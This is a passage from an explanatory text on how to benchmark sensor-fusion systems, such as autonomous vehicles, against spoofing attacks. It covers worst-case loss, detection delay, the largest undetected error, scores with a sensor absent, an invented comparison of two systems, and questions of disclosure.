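and the task loss is P₀ − W(k). Plotting this loss for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows where the system breaks down. For a median of five identical sensors, the loss stays small up to k = 2 and then has no limit. A trained fusion model may already lose most of its accuracy at k = 1. Here P should measure the outcome that matters, such as whether the system detects the car directly ahead, because an average over all objects can hide the attack.

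Testers should report the worst set of channels, S, along with the value of W(k) it produced. Designers can then see which sensors to protect or which part of the fusion software to change.

**Detection delay at a fixed false-alarm rate.** Lowering a detector's alarm threshold can make it react faster but also causes more false alarms. Delays are therefore comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, which should be stated per hour of operation rather than per reading. At ten readings per second, a test that rejects 5% of true readings would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

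Attacks that the detector misses should count as infinite delays, because leaving them out could make a detector look faster when it misses the hardest attacks. The median delay remains usable as long as the detector catches more than half of the attacks. Whether a delay is short enough depends on the system. An alarm within 15 minutes may help a water plant, but it would usually be too late for a car under the satellite attack by Shen and colleagues.

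**The largest undetected error.** If x is the true state and x̂ the system's estimate, this score is

E(k) = the largest ‖x̂ − x‖ over all attacks on k channels that raise no alarm.

The largest error an attacker can cause has physical units, so users can compare it with what the machine can tolerate, such as the distance between a car and the edge of the road. As with certified accuracy, known attacks and proofs bound this error from opposite sides. If the best known attack shifts a car's position by 2 metres and a proof rules out shifts of more than 5 metres, the largest possible shift is between 2 and 5 metres.

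**The loss when a sensor is absent.** Let R be the score that the remaining channels can achieve when the attacked ones are switched off. The total loss then splits into two parts:

P₀ − P(S) = (P₀ − R) + (R − P(S)).

The term P₀ − R is the loss from missing the sensor's information, which no defence can recover without another source. The term R − P(S) is the additional loss from false data, which a better fusion method might prevent. In the KITTI experiment by Yang, Lin and colleagues, attacking the LiDAR channel lowered average precision for cars by 0.919, and only 0.003 of this came from missing information.

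Testers should measure R with the best available system for the remaining channels. Blanking one input of the fusion model can give a misleading result. For example, CLOCs scored 0 without a camera before the repair and 0.94 after it. Even the best available system gives only a lower limit on what the remaining channels could achieve.

### An invented example

The choice between an average and a worst-case score can decide which system looks more robust. Suppose two systems each have three sensors, and an attacker can compromise any one of them. These scores are invented, and higher is better:

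| System | Sensor 1 attacked | Sensor 2 attacked | Sensor 3 attacked | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 87 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 66 |

System A has the higher mean score, 70 to 68, but system B has the higher worst-case score, 66 to 35. The mean weights all three sensors equally, which might be right if faults struck at random, but an attacker who knows system A will choose sensor 3.

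Let q be the share of attacks that target sensor 3, with the rest divided equally between the other two. System A's expected score is then 87.5 − 52.5q, while system B's is always 68, so system A is better on average only if q is below about 0.37. Random targeting gives a q of about 0.33, so A loses its lead if the attacker slightly prefers its weak sensor.

The fifth score shows how to address that weakness. If system A scores 86 with sensor 3 switched off, its other two sensors provide enough information for the task, and better fusion could recover up to 51 points. If it scores only 35, the other two don't provide enough, and the designers need to protect sensor 3 or add another source.

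### Are worst-case tests realistic?

A common objection to worst-case tests is that they describe attacks nobody could carry out. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, points out that a false reading matters only if it survives fusion and all the later stages of the software. For example, an attacker might try to make a vehicle brake hard by creating a false car with laser pulses. The false car would have to appear very close to trigger the brakes directly, and creating objects within 5 metres is difficult against modern sensors.

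But later stages can also make an attack easier. According to the same survey, a moving false car at medium distance can be enough to make the vehicle brake, because the prediction software extends the false car's path and predicts a collision. Testing the detector alone could therefore overestimate the danger of some attacks and underestimate that of others. This is a good reason to test the whole system, but not to replace the worst case with an average.

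The objection does apply to tests with an unrealistic budget. If no real attacker could control both the camera and the LiDAR of a moving car, a system's score against such an attacker is weak evidence of its safety. Gilmer and colleagues made the same complaint about invisible changes to images. Testers can reduce the problem by deriving the budget from physical experiments, as Zhang and colleagues did for deleted laser points, and by checking their simulations against real data. Gao and colleagues checked their simulated weather by training classifiers on real rain and fog, which then recognised about 98% of the simulated rain and fog.

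An average score over typical signals predicts the everyday performance of ships and aircraft better than a worst-case score does, because they mostly meet crude interference that may not be meant for them. Users who face both this interference and worst-case attacks need both scores.

### Cost and the risk of helping attackers

Most research groups could not test every set of channels with optimised attacks, over time and in the physical world, but they can reduce the work by searching for attacks in simulation first. For a car with three groups of sensors and k of at most 2, there are six sets to attack and two basic aims, hiding a real object and creating a false one, so each scene needs twelve searches. Researchers can then try the one or two most damaging attacks on a test track. If the simulator misrepresents how a sensor responds to a false signal, the search may pick the wrong attack,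 so the track tests should also include a few attacks that looked harmless in simulation.

Carmakers would avoid some of the cost of testing because they already have the vehicles, tracks and fusion software that academic researchers lack.

Publishing benchmark results could help attackers, especially if the results identify the weakest set of channels or include working attacks. Testers can inform the manufacturer first, then publish the scores, and release the details later. Zhang and colleagues released the code that generates their attacks so that others can repeat the tests and update them as attack equipment improves. The code alters recorded data but does not operate a laser, so it is of limited use to attackers.

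Keeping a benchmark secret has drawbacks too, because outsiders cannot check its results and designers cannot find out why their system failed. Secrecy may also give little protection, since attackers can often discover a weakness on their own. For example, an attacker on a power grid can learn its structure from recorded readings. The case for withholding details is strongest when the manufacturer cannot fix the weakness quickly, as with satellite receivers already installed on thousands of ships and aircraft.
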